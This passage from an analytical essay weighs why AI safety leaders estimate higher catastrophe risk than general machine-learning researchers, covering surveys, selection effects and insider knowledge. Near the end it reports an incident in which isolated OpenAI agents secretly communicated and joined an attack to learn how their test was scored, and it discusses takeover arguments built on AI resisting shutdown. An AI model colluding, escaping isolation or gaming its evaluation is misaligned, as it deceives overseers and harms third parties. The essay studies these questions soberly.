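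Grace and colleagues review several surveys by other teams. In a 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors, the median probability for an extremely bad effect was 2%. In 2022, 36% of computational linguistics researchers agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In 2023, 17% of 216 computer science professors said they were pessimistic about where AI would end up. These varied results are compatible, because someone could give extinction a 5% chance, call a catastrophe plausible and still feel optimistic overall.

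Who chooses to take part can affect the figures even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found that the Harvard audience, before the event began, gave a mean of 50.5% on a question adapted from ESPAI's general version, which is higher than the safety leaders' mean. The wording was slightly different, and people chose from ranges instead of typing a number, but the mean was probably higher mainly because the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI and existential risk.

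Another very low figure comes from a survey that did not ask for a probability. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report asking more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", as part of a project led from University College London. Respondents answered in their own words, and only 3% named existential risks. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that AI researchers are much more "normal" than the public debate suggests, and that their worries resemble those of the general public. They also object to surveys that ask for the probability of a catastrophe, because they think these hide the uncertainty and diversity usual in science.

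Their 3% is compatible with ESPAI's 10% because the first is a share of people and the second is the probability that a typical person assigns. Each respondent to the open question could name only one worry. A researcher who thinks AI is certain to spread false information and has a 10% chance of causing extinction might name false information, because it is already happening. If every researcher answered this way, the median probability of extinction would be 10% and nobody would name extinction as their main worry.

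ESPAI respondents gave a median estimate of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, but they worried more about other problems. In the 2024 round, 83% of those asked thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. The figures were 46% and 43% for the two scenarios about powerful AI systems with the wrong goals.

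Respondents in the 2023 round similarly distinguished between how serious a problem is and what to do about it. They read the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of these respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. More than half of those asked also thought people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Many machine-learning researchers evidently don't consider themselves alarmed, even though they give extinction a probability that would worry an outsider.

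O'Donovan's result suggests that few general researchers treat the danger as their first concern, which the median of 10% does not show. General researchers and safety leaders may therefore differ more in how they prioritize the danger than in how likely they think it is. The 10%, not the 3%, is still the figure to compare with the safety leaders' answers, because they were asked about probability.

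A small poll from October 2026 is weak evidence that concern is common outside the safety field. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, another 33% found it somewhat plausible, and only 8% found it not at all plausible. Most still saw the main dangers in how people might use AI, and almost half expected its long-term effect on humanity to be good.

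The poll cannot narrow the estimate of the gap because a "major risk" need not involve extinction and "very plausible" does not specify a probability. With so few respondents, chance could move the 30% by about nine points in either direction. The respondents also answered a few weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation, when warnings from lab employees were receiving heavy news coverage.

### Whether ESPAI leans towards alarm

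Critics have argued that ESPAI overstates researchers' concern. If so, safety leaders' estimates are more than 2.5 times those of general researchers.

One complaint about the 2023 survey concerns its questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who was sent the survey but declined to take part after reading it. He said that many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required people to assume machines would one day outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions about extinction included no explanation of how it would happen.

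Dietterich's point about assumptions does not apply to the best-known results. None of the three versions of the extinction question requires respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence, and the question that does produced a lower mean. Van Erven's objection is harder to answer. A respondent with no mechanism in mind has little to base a number on, and when AI Impacts specified a mechanism, loss of control, the median rose. Grace says the team tested the questions on people who explained their thinking aloud. She also points out that half of the 2023 respondents considered everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before seeing any question about extinction.

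Some researchers also suspected that the survey's funding had influenced its questions, according to Scientific American. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, which are part of or close to effective altruism, a movement that has made AI risk one of its main causes. Grace replied that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think, and that she had written one of the best pieces against the argument that AI will drive humanity extinct. In the FAQ, she adds that funding for such work is easy to find and that much of it is used to pay respondents, in order to attract people who would otherwise not bother. This makes deliberate distortion unlikely, but people who worry about AI risk could still write questions that seem neutral to them and slanted to others.

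The most serious doubt concerns nonrespondents, who made up about 85% of those invited in 2023 and 90% in 2024. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation and suspected that busy senior people often did the same, leaving more junior respondents. She also objected that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics. The loss of senior respondents probably had little effect on the results, since Grace and colleagues found that senior and junior respondents gave similar probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. Leaving out the ethics conferences could matter more, because people who study AI's present harms may well give extinction a lower probability, though nobody knows how many of them a wider survey would add.

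AI Impacts has several replies to the broader worry that concerned people are more likely to respond:

- Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the final page, so few can have left in protest at the questions about extinction.
- In 2022 the team varied the logos on its invitations, including that of MIRI, and got similar response rates with each. Grace concedes that this was not a careful experiment.
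- People who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond and gave higher estimates than others. Their absence lowers the overall figure.
- Women were also less likely to respond, and expected less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited.
- The median in 2023 was still 5% among respondents who had given the subject little or no previous thought, and who presumably did not take part out of concern about it.

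The last point is the strongest, because it shows that committed safety advocates did not produce the 5% median. It is less informative about people who never opened the survey. Some may have ignored it because they find speculation about future AI pointless, and they would probably have given low numbers. The median could fall below 5% even if nonrespondents differed only modestly from respondents. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If fewer than about 49% of nonrespondents would have done so, the median for everyone invited was below 5%. An even smaller difference would lower the 10% median from 2024, since only 51% of respondents gave that much or more.

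Non-response is much less of a problem for the weaker claim that many machine-learning researchers take the possibility seriously. Even if everyone who ignored the 2024 invitation had answered zero, hundreds of published researchers would still have put the risk at 10% or more. Estimating the exact median would require better data. A commenter under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the 2023 results, proposed writing to a random sample of about 4,000 researchers and paying them $100 each, which might cost less and get more replies. Paul Christiano responded by asking how large the commenter thought the bias was. Grace lists a similar test among possible improvements, in which some respondents would be paid much more than $50 to see whether their answers differ.

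## The case that selection explains the gap

Safety researchers may give higher estimates than other machine-learning researchers because the people who take up safety work already think the risk is high. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in three may feel obliged to work on it, but at one in a thousand most people will choose another career. If this explains the gap, the field's average mainly reflects who joined, and an outsider can learn almost nothing about AI from a median of 25% among safety leaders.

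Selection can produce this gap even if safety researchers are careful and honest. People only need to disagree about the risk before they choose their jobs, and to choose partly based on their estimates. The Harvard audience's mean estimate was above the safety leaders' even before the event on AI risk began, which suggests how strong self-selection can be.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 40% of all machine-learning researchers put the risk at 2%, 30% put it at 10%, 20% put it at 30%, and the remaining 10% put it at 75%. Their median is 10% and their mean is about 17%, close to the real results of the 2024 ESPAI round. Suppose also that the chance of entering safety work is proportional to a researcher's estimate, so that someone at 30% is three times as likely to enter as someone at 10%. Multiplying each group's share by its estimate gives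 0.8, 3, 6 and 7.5, and dividing these by their total of 17.3 gives each group's share of the safety field:

| Estimate | Share of all researchers | Share of the safety field |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40% | 5% |
| 10% | 30% | 17% |
| 30% | 20% | 35% |
| 75% | 10% | 43% |

The median estimate in the safety field is 30% and the mean is about 45%, although nobody in the field knows more about AI than anyone outside it. Under this rule, the field's mean equals the general mean plus the variance (the average squared distance of the estimates from their mean) divided by the general mean. Selection therefore creates a larger gap when researchers disagree more to begin with.

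This rule makes someone at 75% nearly 38 times as likely to enter as someone at 2%, which may be too steep. But much weaker selection would be enough to explain the gap. If the chance of entering were proportional to the square root of the estimate, the most worried group would be only about six times as likely to enter as the least worried, and the field would still have a median of 30% and a mean of 31%. If nobody at 2% entered and everyone else were equally likely to, the median would be 20% (halfway between the two middle answers) and the mean 27.5%. The actual median and mean for safety leaders in February 2026 were 25% and 34%.

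Selection alone could therefore produce a gap as large as the one observed, but the example does not show that it did. A single survey would look much the same if safety researchers had started with typical views and raised their estimates after studying the subject.

Selection can also lower the average risk estimate in the group left behind. A forum participant suggested that some professional forecasters may have come to think the risk was considerable and left to become safety researchers. This could matter in a small group, but it can hardly have changed ESPAI's results, because the safety field is tiny compared with machine learning.

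### The stages at which selection acts

The example has only one selection step. In reality, a person's estimate can affect whether they enter the field, get hired, stay, are invited to a survey, reply to it, and state a figure in public.

Expectations about timing also affect who enters the field. A reader of the February 2026 results pointed out that people who think AGI is very far away have less reason to become safety leaders. People who worry about AI's present harms and do not expect AGI soon often call themselves AI ethicists, and few of them would attend a summit on existential security.

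Hiring can sort people further, because organisations with strong views tend to attract and choose applicants who share them. In Bensinger's 2021 survey, respondents from MIRI gave much higher estimates than the other respondents. Hiring could have caused this difference, but so could years of conversation among colleagues.

People who stop believing in the danger may leave the field, and a survey of safety researchers is then unlikely to reach them. *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk* is a first-person account by someone with a background in mathematics and computer science, who found that no argument for the risk stayed convincing once restated in different terms. Labs can also lose their most worried staff, as Anthropic lost Coxon.

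Invitations can introduce a less obvious bias. In one forum discussion, a participant paid attention only to people who had shown that they could reason seriously about strange futures, and could think of none who put the risk below about 10%. Another participant suggested several possible counterexamples, and argued that someone who concludes that nobody can usefully influence the long-term future will work on other problems, and so will never write anything that shows they can reason this way. As an analogy, the second participant had never demonstrated any skill in tax policy, because other subjects seemed more important. Organisers who invite people with a record of thinking about existential risk may therefore miss careful people who considered it briefly and moved on.

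Worried people may also be more likely to reply. Bensinger checked this for MIRI, whose staff made up about 15% of the people he contacted and 19% of the respondents who named an employer, a difference of about one person.

ESPAI could have the same problem. One forum participant calculated that if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond, a survey in which 40% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% would imply that only about 20% of all researchers would do so, although the participant thought a threefold difference implausibly large. Any such bias makes the gap between general researchers and safety researchers look smaller than it is. AI Impacts tried to limit this bias, and points out that its response rate was 15% in 2023, compared with 4% for the survey by O'Donovan's team. The safety surveys of 2020 and 2021 had much higher response rates, which left less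 room for such bias.

Selection may skew estimates low when people give them under their own names. On the second question in Bensinger's survey, respondents who left their employer blank gave a mean of 45%, compared with 28% for those who named an employer other than MIRI. Some of the first group may have worked at MIRI, but people with high estimates may also have been more reluctant to give identifying details.

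Small effects at each stage multiply. An anonymous survey involves five of the stages, all except speaking in public. If the most worried researchers were 44% more likely than the least worried to get through each of the five, they would be about six times as likely to end up in the results, which is as much selection as the square-root version of the invented example requires.

### Pressures on the answer itself

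Even a representative sample could give distorted answers. Respondents may have wanted to please Bensinger, and he mentioned that those who had followed the online discussion behind the survey might also have anchored on it, shifting their answers toward the views they had just read.

People can raise or lower their estimates to suit their audience. The respondent who felt odd about giving 65% in the 2020 survey had also noticed giving unusually low probabilities of transformative AI within ten years when talking to people who seemed likely to find high ones off-putting. Another forum participant expected people who work on existential risk full time to give higher estimates, because their listeners mostly share their concern and a high estimate makes those listeners feel that they have chosen the right cause.

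Critics more often point to careers. One commenter argued that all of safety researchers' job security and status depends on the risk being high. Michael Aird, who had a database of estimates and was puzzled by Bensinger's results, acknowledged a similar pressure on himself. He had done some AI-related work and expected to do more, so higher estimates made his work seem more important. *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk* said that mathematics and computer science already offered wealth, fun and respect, and that work on existential risk promised the one thing left to want, "cosmic significance".

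Other participants found the financial argument weak. People with the skills for safety work could usually find other jobs, so few of them depend on the danger for their income, and anyone who mainly wanted to be rich or famous would choose a different career. The argument is also easy to reverse, because AI developers profit when the public thinks the risk is low. And the same argument would apply to people who study nuclear war or climate change, regardless of how large those risks really are.

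Safety researchers at frontier labs have two conflicting incentives. Their work matters more if the risk is high, but any shares they hold in the company may be worth less if governments and customers come to believe that the risk is high. Without knowing which incentive is stronger for a given person, nobody can say whether that person's estimate is too high or too low.

### The dispute over the 2026 sample

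The most detailed argument about selection came in response to the February 2026 survey. One critic wrote that the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security had selected heavily for people who shared one cluster of views, associated with effective altruism and with two offices where many effective altruists work, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. The critic guessed that the invitees represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

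This critic also described how such a survey could become an echo chamber. Organisers invite people partly because they agree with a set of ideas, recommend memos by some of the most central people in that group, poll the attendees, and present the results as what leaders in the field believe. Several widely read memos had argued for prioritising the danger of humans using AI to seize power, and 43 of the 59 respondents then wanted more resources for it.

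One of the organisers accepted that the group was selected for its views, which seemed reasonable for an event about existential risk, but thought the critic had overstated the memos' influence. The organisers had recommended some memos at first, but soon ranked them by attendees' votes. Memos about the dangers of AI that obeys its users received many votes, while some of those the organisers had recommended received fewer. Many attendees had probably answered before they read the memos or saw the full agenda, although the organiser lacked complete data on this. The organiser also thought the results showed a wide range of views.

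Another commenter replied that the organiser had missed the point, because people can care about existential risk without belonging to that cluster. The commenter named five other groups:

- people close to MIRI
- the Pause AI movement, which campaigns for a halt to AI development
- academic machine-learning researchers
- researchers who study safety as a problem of many interacting AI systems and of society and politics
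- people close to Anthropic, who are more favourable to racing ahead

An attendee thought that about two and a half of these five groups had decent representation. The commenter was more concerned that the summit was too large, so averaging mixed the answers of the field's few real leaders with those of many other people. A better test of diversity would be whether the organisers had invited the strongest critics from each group, such as Yudkowsky from the MIRI group.

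The criticism of the guest list is convincing, but it does not show that 25% is too high. More people from MIRI and Pause AI would probably have raised the median, and more academic researchers would probably have lowered it. The complaint about the memos mainly concerns a different question, about how to allocate resources. The memos could have affected the risk estimates only indirectly, for example by leading more respondents to count permanent rule by a small group as disempowerment.

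### The comparison with philosophers of religion

Philosophy has a similar gap between specialists and the field as a whole. In one round of the PhilPapers survey, which asks philosophers for their views on major philosophical questions, 70% of 1,803 respondents accepted or leaned towards atheism and 16% favoured theism. Among the 101 specialists in the philosophy of religion, 20% favoured atheism and 69% favoured theism.

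*Interesting Discussion of the Results of Helen de Cruz's Recent Survey* (2012) describes a debate about whether such results should make other philosophers less confident in atheism, and whether non-experts should defer to philosophers of religion. The main reply was that people who already believe in God are more likely to choose philosophy of religion, and that they are then biased in judging its arguments. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* argues instead that if any group counts as the relevant experts, it is philosophers of religion. Some defenders of theism go further, concluding that other philosophers are too confident in atheism because they have not studied the arguments.

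After an article cited Bensinger's results in a discussion of what machine-learning researchers believe, a forum commenter applied the comparison to AI. The commenter wrote that using Bensinger's sample without a caveat was like citing philosophers of religion to show that most philosophers are theists. Someone who attributes theism among philosophers of religion to selection, but treats safety researchers' estimates as expert knowledge, needs to explain what makes the cases different.

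Religious belief and worry about AI may differ in when they begin. Many people get their religion from their parents, long before they read any philosophy. Few people grow up expecting an AI catastrophe, so a researcher who was worried before entering the field had probably already met some arguments, and that worry may itself be a response to evidence.

But adults also absorb beliefs from the people around them. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, discusses an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Most Oxford graduate students of his generation accepted a distinction between statements true by meaning alone and statements that depend on facts about the world, while most students at Harvard rejected it. They had presumably all met serious arguments, but their choice of university seems to have influenced which ones convinced them. The social circle in which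 someone first hears about AI risk could have a similar effect.

De Cruz also surveyed philosophers of religion about the influences on their work. She concluded that factors such as upbringing and education definitely affected their views, and tentatively concluded that this should worry them. Earlier studies she cites found that theists and atheists each rated arguments for their own position on God's existence more favourably. If AI researchers judge arguments the same way, working in the field could strengthen the beliefs that led people to join it, and years of study would be weaker evidence of knowledge than they appear.

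### Replies to the selection view

Self-selection happens in other fields too. People who become epidemiologists presumably think epidemics matter more than most people do, but this is a poor reason to ignore their forecasts. However, epidemiologists regularly learn from real outbreaks where they were wrong. Safety researchers can test some of their ideas on existing models, but nobody can check a p(doom) this way, so biases people bring to the field may last longer.

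Selection can also lower the estimates, especially at frontier labs. Some of the most worried people refuse to work there because they think they would be adding to the danger. High pay gives those who join an incentive to believe that their work is safe. In the invented example, if everyone with an estimate of 75% refused to join a lab and the other safety researchers were equally likely to join, the mean among safety staff at labs would be about 22%, compared with 45% for the whole field. In Bensinger's survey, respondents from OpenAI gave a mean of about 21%, roughly half the overall figure. This fits the pattern, but at most about nine people from OpenAI responded.

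Another reply is that the origin of a belief does not settle whether it is true, though philosophers disagree about how much the origin should matter. Roger White compares some accidental influences to a pill that randomly lowers a person's confidence in a claim to 10% or raises it to 70%. Anyone who learnt they had taken such a pill would have good reason to doubt their new level of confidence. Others, including Miriam Schoenfield and Katia Vavova, reply that reasonable people can sometimes draw different conclusions from the same evidence, so an accidental influence does not always make a belief irrational.

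Unlike White's pill, selection into a field can bring together people who already agree without changing anyone's mind. Learning about this selection therefore gives a safety researcher no new reason to doubt her own arguments, but she should give less weight to her colleagues' agreement, because she would have been among people who agreed with her anyway.

Outsiders should likewise give safety researchers' average estimate less weight, but they cannot infer from this that the risk is low. If they ignored those researchers' estimates completely, they would still have to consider their arguments and the median estimate of 10% among general AI researchers, though non-response may have biased that median too.

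### Data that could separate selection from learning

The most useful evidence would be estimates from the same people before and after they entered the field. If selection explains the gap, new entrants' estimates should already be near the field's median and change little afterwards, whereas if learning explains it, their estimates should start near the median for general researchers and rise. Existing surveys rarely allow this comparison. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with safety concepts, but a single survey cannot establish whether concern or familiarity came first.

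Asking people to remember their earlier views is an easier but weaker method. Most respondents to the 2020 survey recalled giving the "Superintelligence" scenario a higher probability in their first year, which suggests that many people's views change after they enter the field. But memories of old probabilities are unreliable, and a change for one scenario does not show whether their overall p(doom) rose or fell.

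*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* reports the estimates of sceptical and concerned participants before and after they spent 25 to 100 hours on the subject. The organisers chose participants for their existing views, so the results are better evidence about whether discussion changes minds than about why people enter safety work.

To separate selection from learning, a study would have to begin early, for example with students who had not yet chosen a research area. Much of the relevant learning may happen before anyone applies for a safety job, and in a study that began with job applicants, its effects would look like selection. The study would also have to follow people who left the field. If the least worried members dropped out, the average estimate among those who remained would rise even if nobody had changed their mind.

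AI safety training programmes with more qualified applicants than places could provide stronger evidence. They could choose among equally qualified applicants at random, and ask all of them for a p(doom) before the decision and again two years later. If the estimates of those admitted rose more than the estimates of those turned away, the programme probably caused the difference, perhaps by teaching people something true about AI or by surrounding them with worried colleagues. Giving some rejected applicants the same reading to do alone would help distinguish these explanations, because they would meet the arguments without the colleagues.

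## The case that knowledge explains the gap

Safety researchers and lab staff may also give higher estimates because they know more. Safety researchers have spent years on arguments that most machine-learning researchers know only slightly, and lab staff work with AI systems months before the public does. If this explains the gap, outsiders should move their own estimates towards the safety leaders' median of 25%, even if they can't follow the reasoning behind it.

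The extra information could be fairly modest. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence, someone at 10%, the general researchers' median, should move to 25% on learning a fact that is three times as likely to turn up if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Such a fact triples the odds of catastrophe, from 1:9 to 1:3. Reaching the 70% that Conjecture's staff gave would take a fact 21 times as likely, or several weaker ones together.

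This explanation relies on two kinds of knowledge: familiarity with the arguments about AI takeover and experience with unreleased models. A university researcher may have only the first, and an engineer who trains models at a frontier lab may have only the second. Evidence that one kind raises people's estimates of the risk does not show that the other does.

### Field's survey of AI experts

The most detailed evidence on whether experts know the arguments comes from Severin Field's 2025 survey. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Most of the people he emailed had written papers for the NeurIPS conference. He also included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and participants in the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, which funded the survey and supplied most of its safety researchers. About two thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked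 in industry and 9% in AI safety. The safety researchers' average answers are all exact multiples of one seventh, so probably only seven of them answered the questions about their beliefs.

Respondents first rated how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety concepts was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different final goals to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation, because these help achieve almost any final goal. Many arguments that AI could take over depend on this tendency, because even an AI with a harmless goal would then have a reason to resist being switched off.

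| Safety concept | Had never heard of it or only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (building AI to pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed) | 77% | 8% |

Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence. This slightly overstates their ignorance, because 21% is the share who knew the term well or fairly well, and another 16% knew a little about it. Most of the experts still did not know a basic term in the field whose conclusions they were judging.

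Field then asked how much respondents agreed with nine statements. He based these on 42 interviews in which the researcher Vael Gates presented AI experts with standard arguments for existential risk and asked for their reactions. The table shows the average answers for five of the statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
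|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

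People who agreed with one of the first three statements tended to agree with the other two. They also knew fewer safety concepts and wanted AGI sooner. Field calls this outlook "AI as a controllable tool". Supporters of the contrasting outlook, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", agreed with the last two statements, knew more about safety and favoured caution.

These correlations would look the same if experts were spread evenly between the two outlooks, so they do not show that experts fall into two camps. If the same people rated both statements, at least 20% also agreed both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that technical researchers should be concerned about them, since the two shares add up to 120%.

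### Familiarity and concern

Respondents who knew the safety concepts were more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight thought we could always just turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the others. Field concludes that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. He calls the relationship strong, but the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

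The seven safety researchers could account for much of this. Their average of 1.29 means none of them agreed that we can always turn AIs off. If all seven also knew about scalable oversight, leaving them out would raise the 15% to about 22%, though that figure would be based on fewer than 20 people. They could also account for more than half of the −0.23 if they scored at least two points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale. To that extent, Field's correlation only reflects the fact that safety researchers know their own field's terms and worry more than other people, and doesn't explain why they worry more.

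Any correlation that remains among the other respondents may exist either because reading about safety makes people worried or because worried people read more about safety. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the Harvard audience gave high estimates before its event began, which shows that the second happens.

Field's survey also included an experiment that bears on the first explanation. Respondents rated the statements before and after spending a few minutes reading one of four texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the software engineer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a WIRED article, was about AI but did not mention AGI or existential risk. If sceptics doubted the risk mainly because they had never encountered the arguments, the warnings should have moved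 them more than the article did. Respondents became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the four texts had similar effects.

This result is evidence against the idea that a brief introduction to the arguments would close the gap, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of years of study. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

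Some sceptics also gave reasons for rejecting what they read. One compared the text's extrapolation from past growth to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's claim that a chip with as many transistors as the brain has neurons would be as intelligent as a person. Another wrote that trends do not predict the future. These objections may be wrong, but the people who made them understood the argument and disagreed with it.

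Researchers can also understand an idea without knowing its name. Although most respondents barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in advanced AIs, which is close to what the concept implies. General researchers in ESPAI's 2023 round were more doubtful about a related claim. Grace and colleagues listed eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043, and "take actions to attain power" was the only one to which the median respondent gave less than an even chance. General researchers therefore have opinions about a central premise of the takeover argument.

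The most concerned people in Field's survey knew slightly less than others about machine learning. He connects this with the researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between an engineering approach and a philosophical one. The engineering approach starts from the problems of existing systems, while the philosophical approach considers very advanced systems in the abstract and accepts thought experiments that seem implausible given today's systems. Safety researchers know more about the philosophical approach, but a sceptic could reply that the engineering approach is a better guide to what engineers will build. If the sceptic is right, knowing more about the engineering approach might lower a person's estimate of the risk.

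### ESPAI respondents who had thought about the risks

ESPAI has a larger sample for comparing people who have and have not thought about the subject. Grace and colleagues note that in the 2023 round, respondents who had thought more about AI risks seemed to give higher estimates. The median was still the same 5% among those who had thought about the subject little or not at all, though groups with the same median can differ considerably.

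*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports ESPAI's first round in 2016, includes a question about how much respondents had thought about when human-level AI would arrive. But someone can think a great deal about timing without considering whether AI will be dangerous.

The 2023 pattern fits the knowledge view, but here again respondents may have thought more about the risks because they were already worried. A better test would compare safety researchers with the ESPAI respondents who had thought most about the risks. If knowledge of the arguments explains the gap, the two groups should give similar figures, and any remaining difference would need another explanation.

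Comments by Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part in the 2023 survey, lend some indirect support to giving general researchers' estimates less weight. He told Scientific American that he did not think most people answering such surveys were "performing a careful risk analysis", and noted that the organisers did not ask them to justify their predictions. But the same criticism applies to the surveys of safety researchers, some of whom described their own answers as off-the-cuff. Dietterich wanted funding for research to assess each risk and benefit properly, and neither group's estimates can replace that research.

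### What lab staff can see

Lab staff know the capabilities of models that the public has never used. They can also run models on a much larger scale than the public can. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimated that companies have something like 10,000 times as much computing power for using their own AIs as an ordinary user has. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.

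METR's investigation at Anthropic gave four outsiders a rare look at this information. They received benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently the company trained them, and figures on computing power. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the material covered three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October 2026. Scores on Anthropic's overall index of capabilities had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

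Outsiders could not have seen the acceleration clearly. thezvi thinks someone looking only at public models could have argued that progress had jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Some well-informed people did underestimate the acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, who has studied the arguments closely enough to estimate deaths after an AI takeover, expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate that the speedup was at least 1.5 times. In this case, insiders had information that studying the arguments could not provide, and what they said about it beforehand was roughly right.

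But the information was about how fast AI is improving, which affects when a catastrophe might happen more than whether it will. Among the safety leaders surveyed in February 2026, people who expected AGI sooner gave only slightly higher estimates of the risk by 2100. Private information about speed could therefore explain why Hubinger and Christiano assign so much risk to the next few years, but it is a poor explanation for the gap in surveys that cover the rest of the century or set no deadline.

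Information about whether AI systems turn against their developers' wishes would be more relevant to those surveys, and the most striking example is already public. METR reported in its *Brief independent investigation* of the Hugging Face break-in, published on 26 August, that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their test would be scored. Mother Jones cites the incident as an example of models putting a good score ahead of what their designers wanted.

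People who already feared misaligned AI will see the break-in as an early case of what they predicted. A sceptic can point out that the agents wanted a high score, not power over anyone, and that OpenAI could investigate and contain them afterwards. Both can read the same account, so their disagreement is no longer about private information. If knowledge explains the gap between lab staff and outsiders, publishing such accounts should bring outsiders' estimates closer to those of lab staff. The latest ESPAI answers are from December 2024, too early to show whether this has happened.

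### The evidence that stays private

Anthropic cut parts of METR's report, which originally ran to about 100 pages, including the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow AI research down. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. He wanted to protect commercial secrets and to avoid making the risks worse by showing other developers how to go faster.

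The public therefore has to trust the people who had access. The investigators may well deserve that trust, but they were less detached than a bank examiner would be. Mother Jones reports that one of the report's co-authors received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project, and that METR had acknowledged in May that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR takes no money from the labs, and has since changed its policy so that anyone in that position would have to withdraw.

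METR remained uncertain even with its access. Its team disagreed about some points, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Chan and Huamani list other caveats in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. The acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, or Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, making the recent gains look larger. METR also wrote that its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. An employee who sees only part of a company's research could easily have an understanding as incomplete as METR's was earlier.

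Insiders at different companies can also see different things. OpenAI's own data showed only a small increase in the rate of progress, even though many of its employees were using AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic could both report honestly on the systems they work with and leave an outsider with opposite impressions.

### How reliable insiders' impressions are

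Direct experience of a system can mislead people even about something measurable, such as its effect on their own work. Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the figure they had reported a few months earlier with an older model. Yet METR thought the company as a whole was improving its models only about twice as fast as before. Both figures can be true, because research also has to wait for experiments and computing power. But the estimates came from informal polls and interviews, and METR found them hard to interpret.

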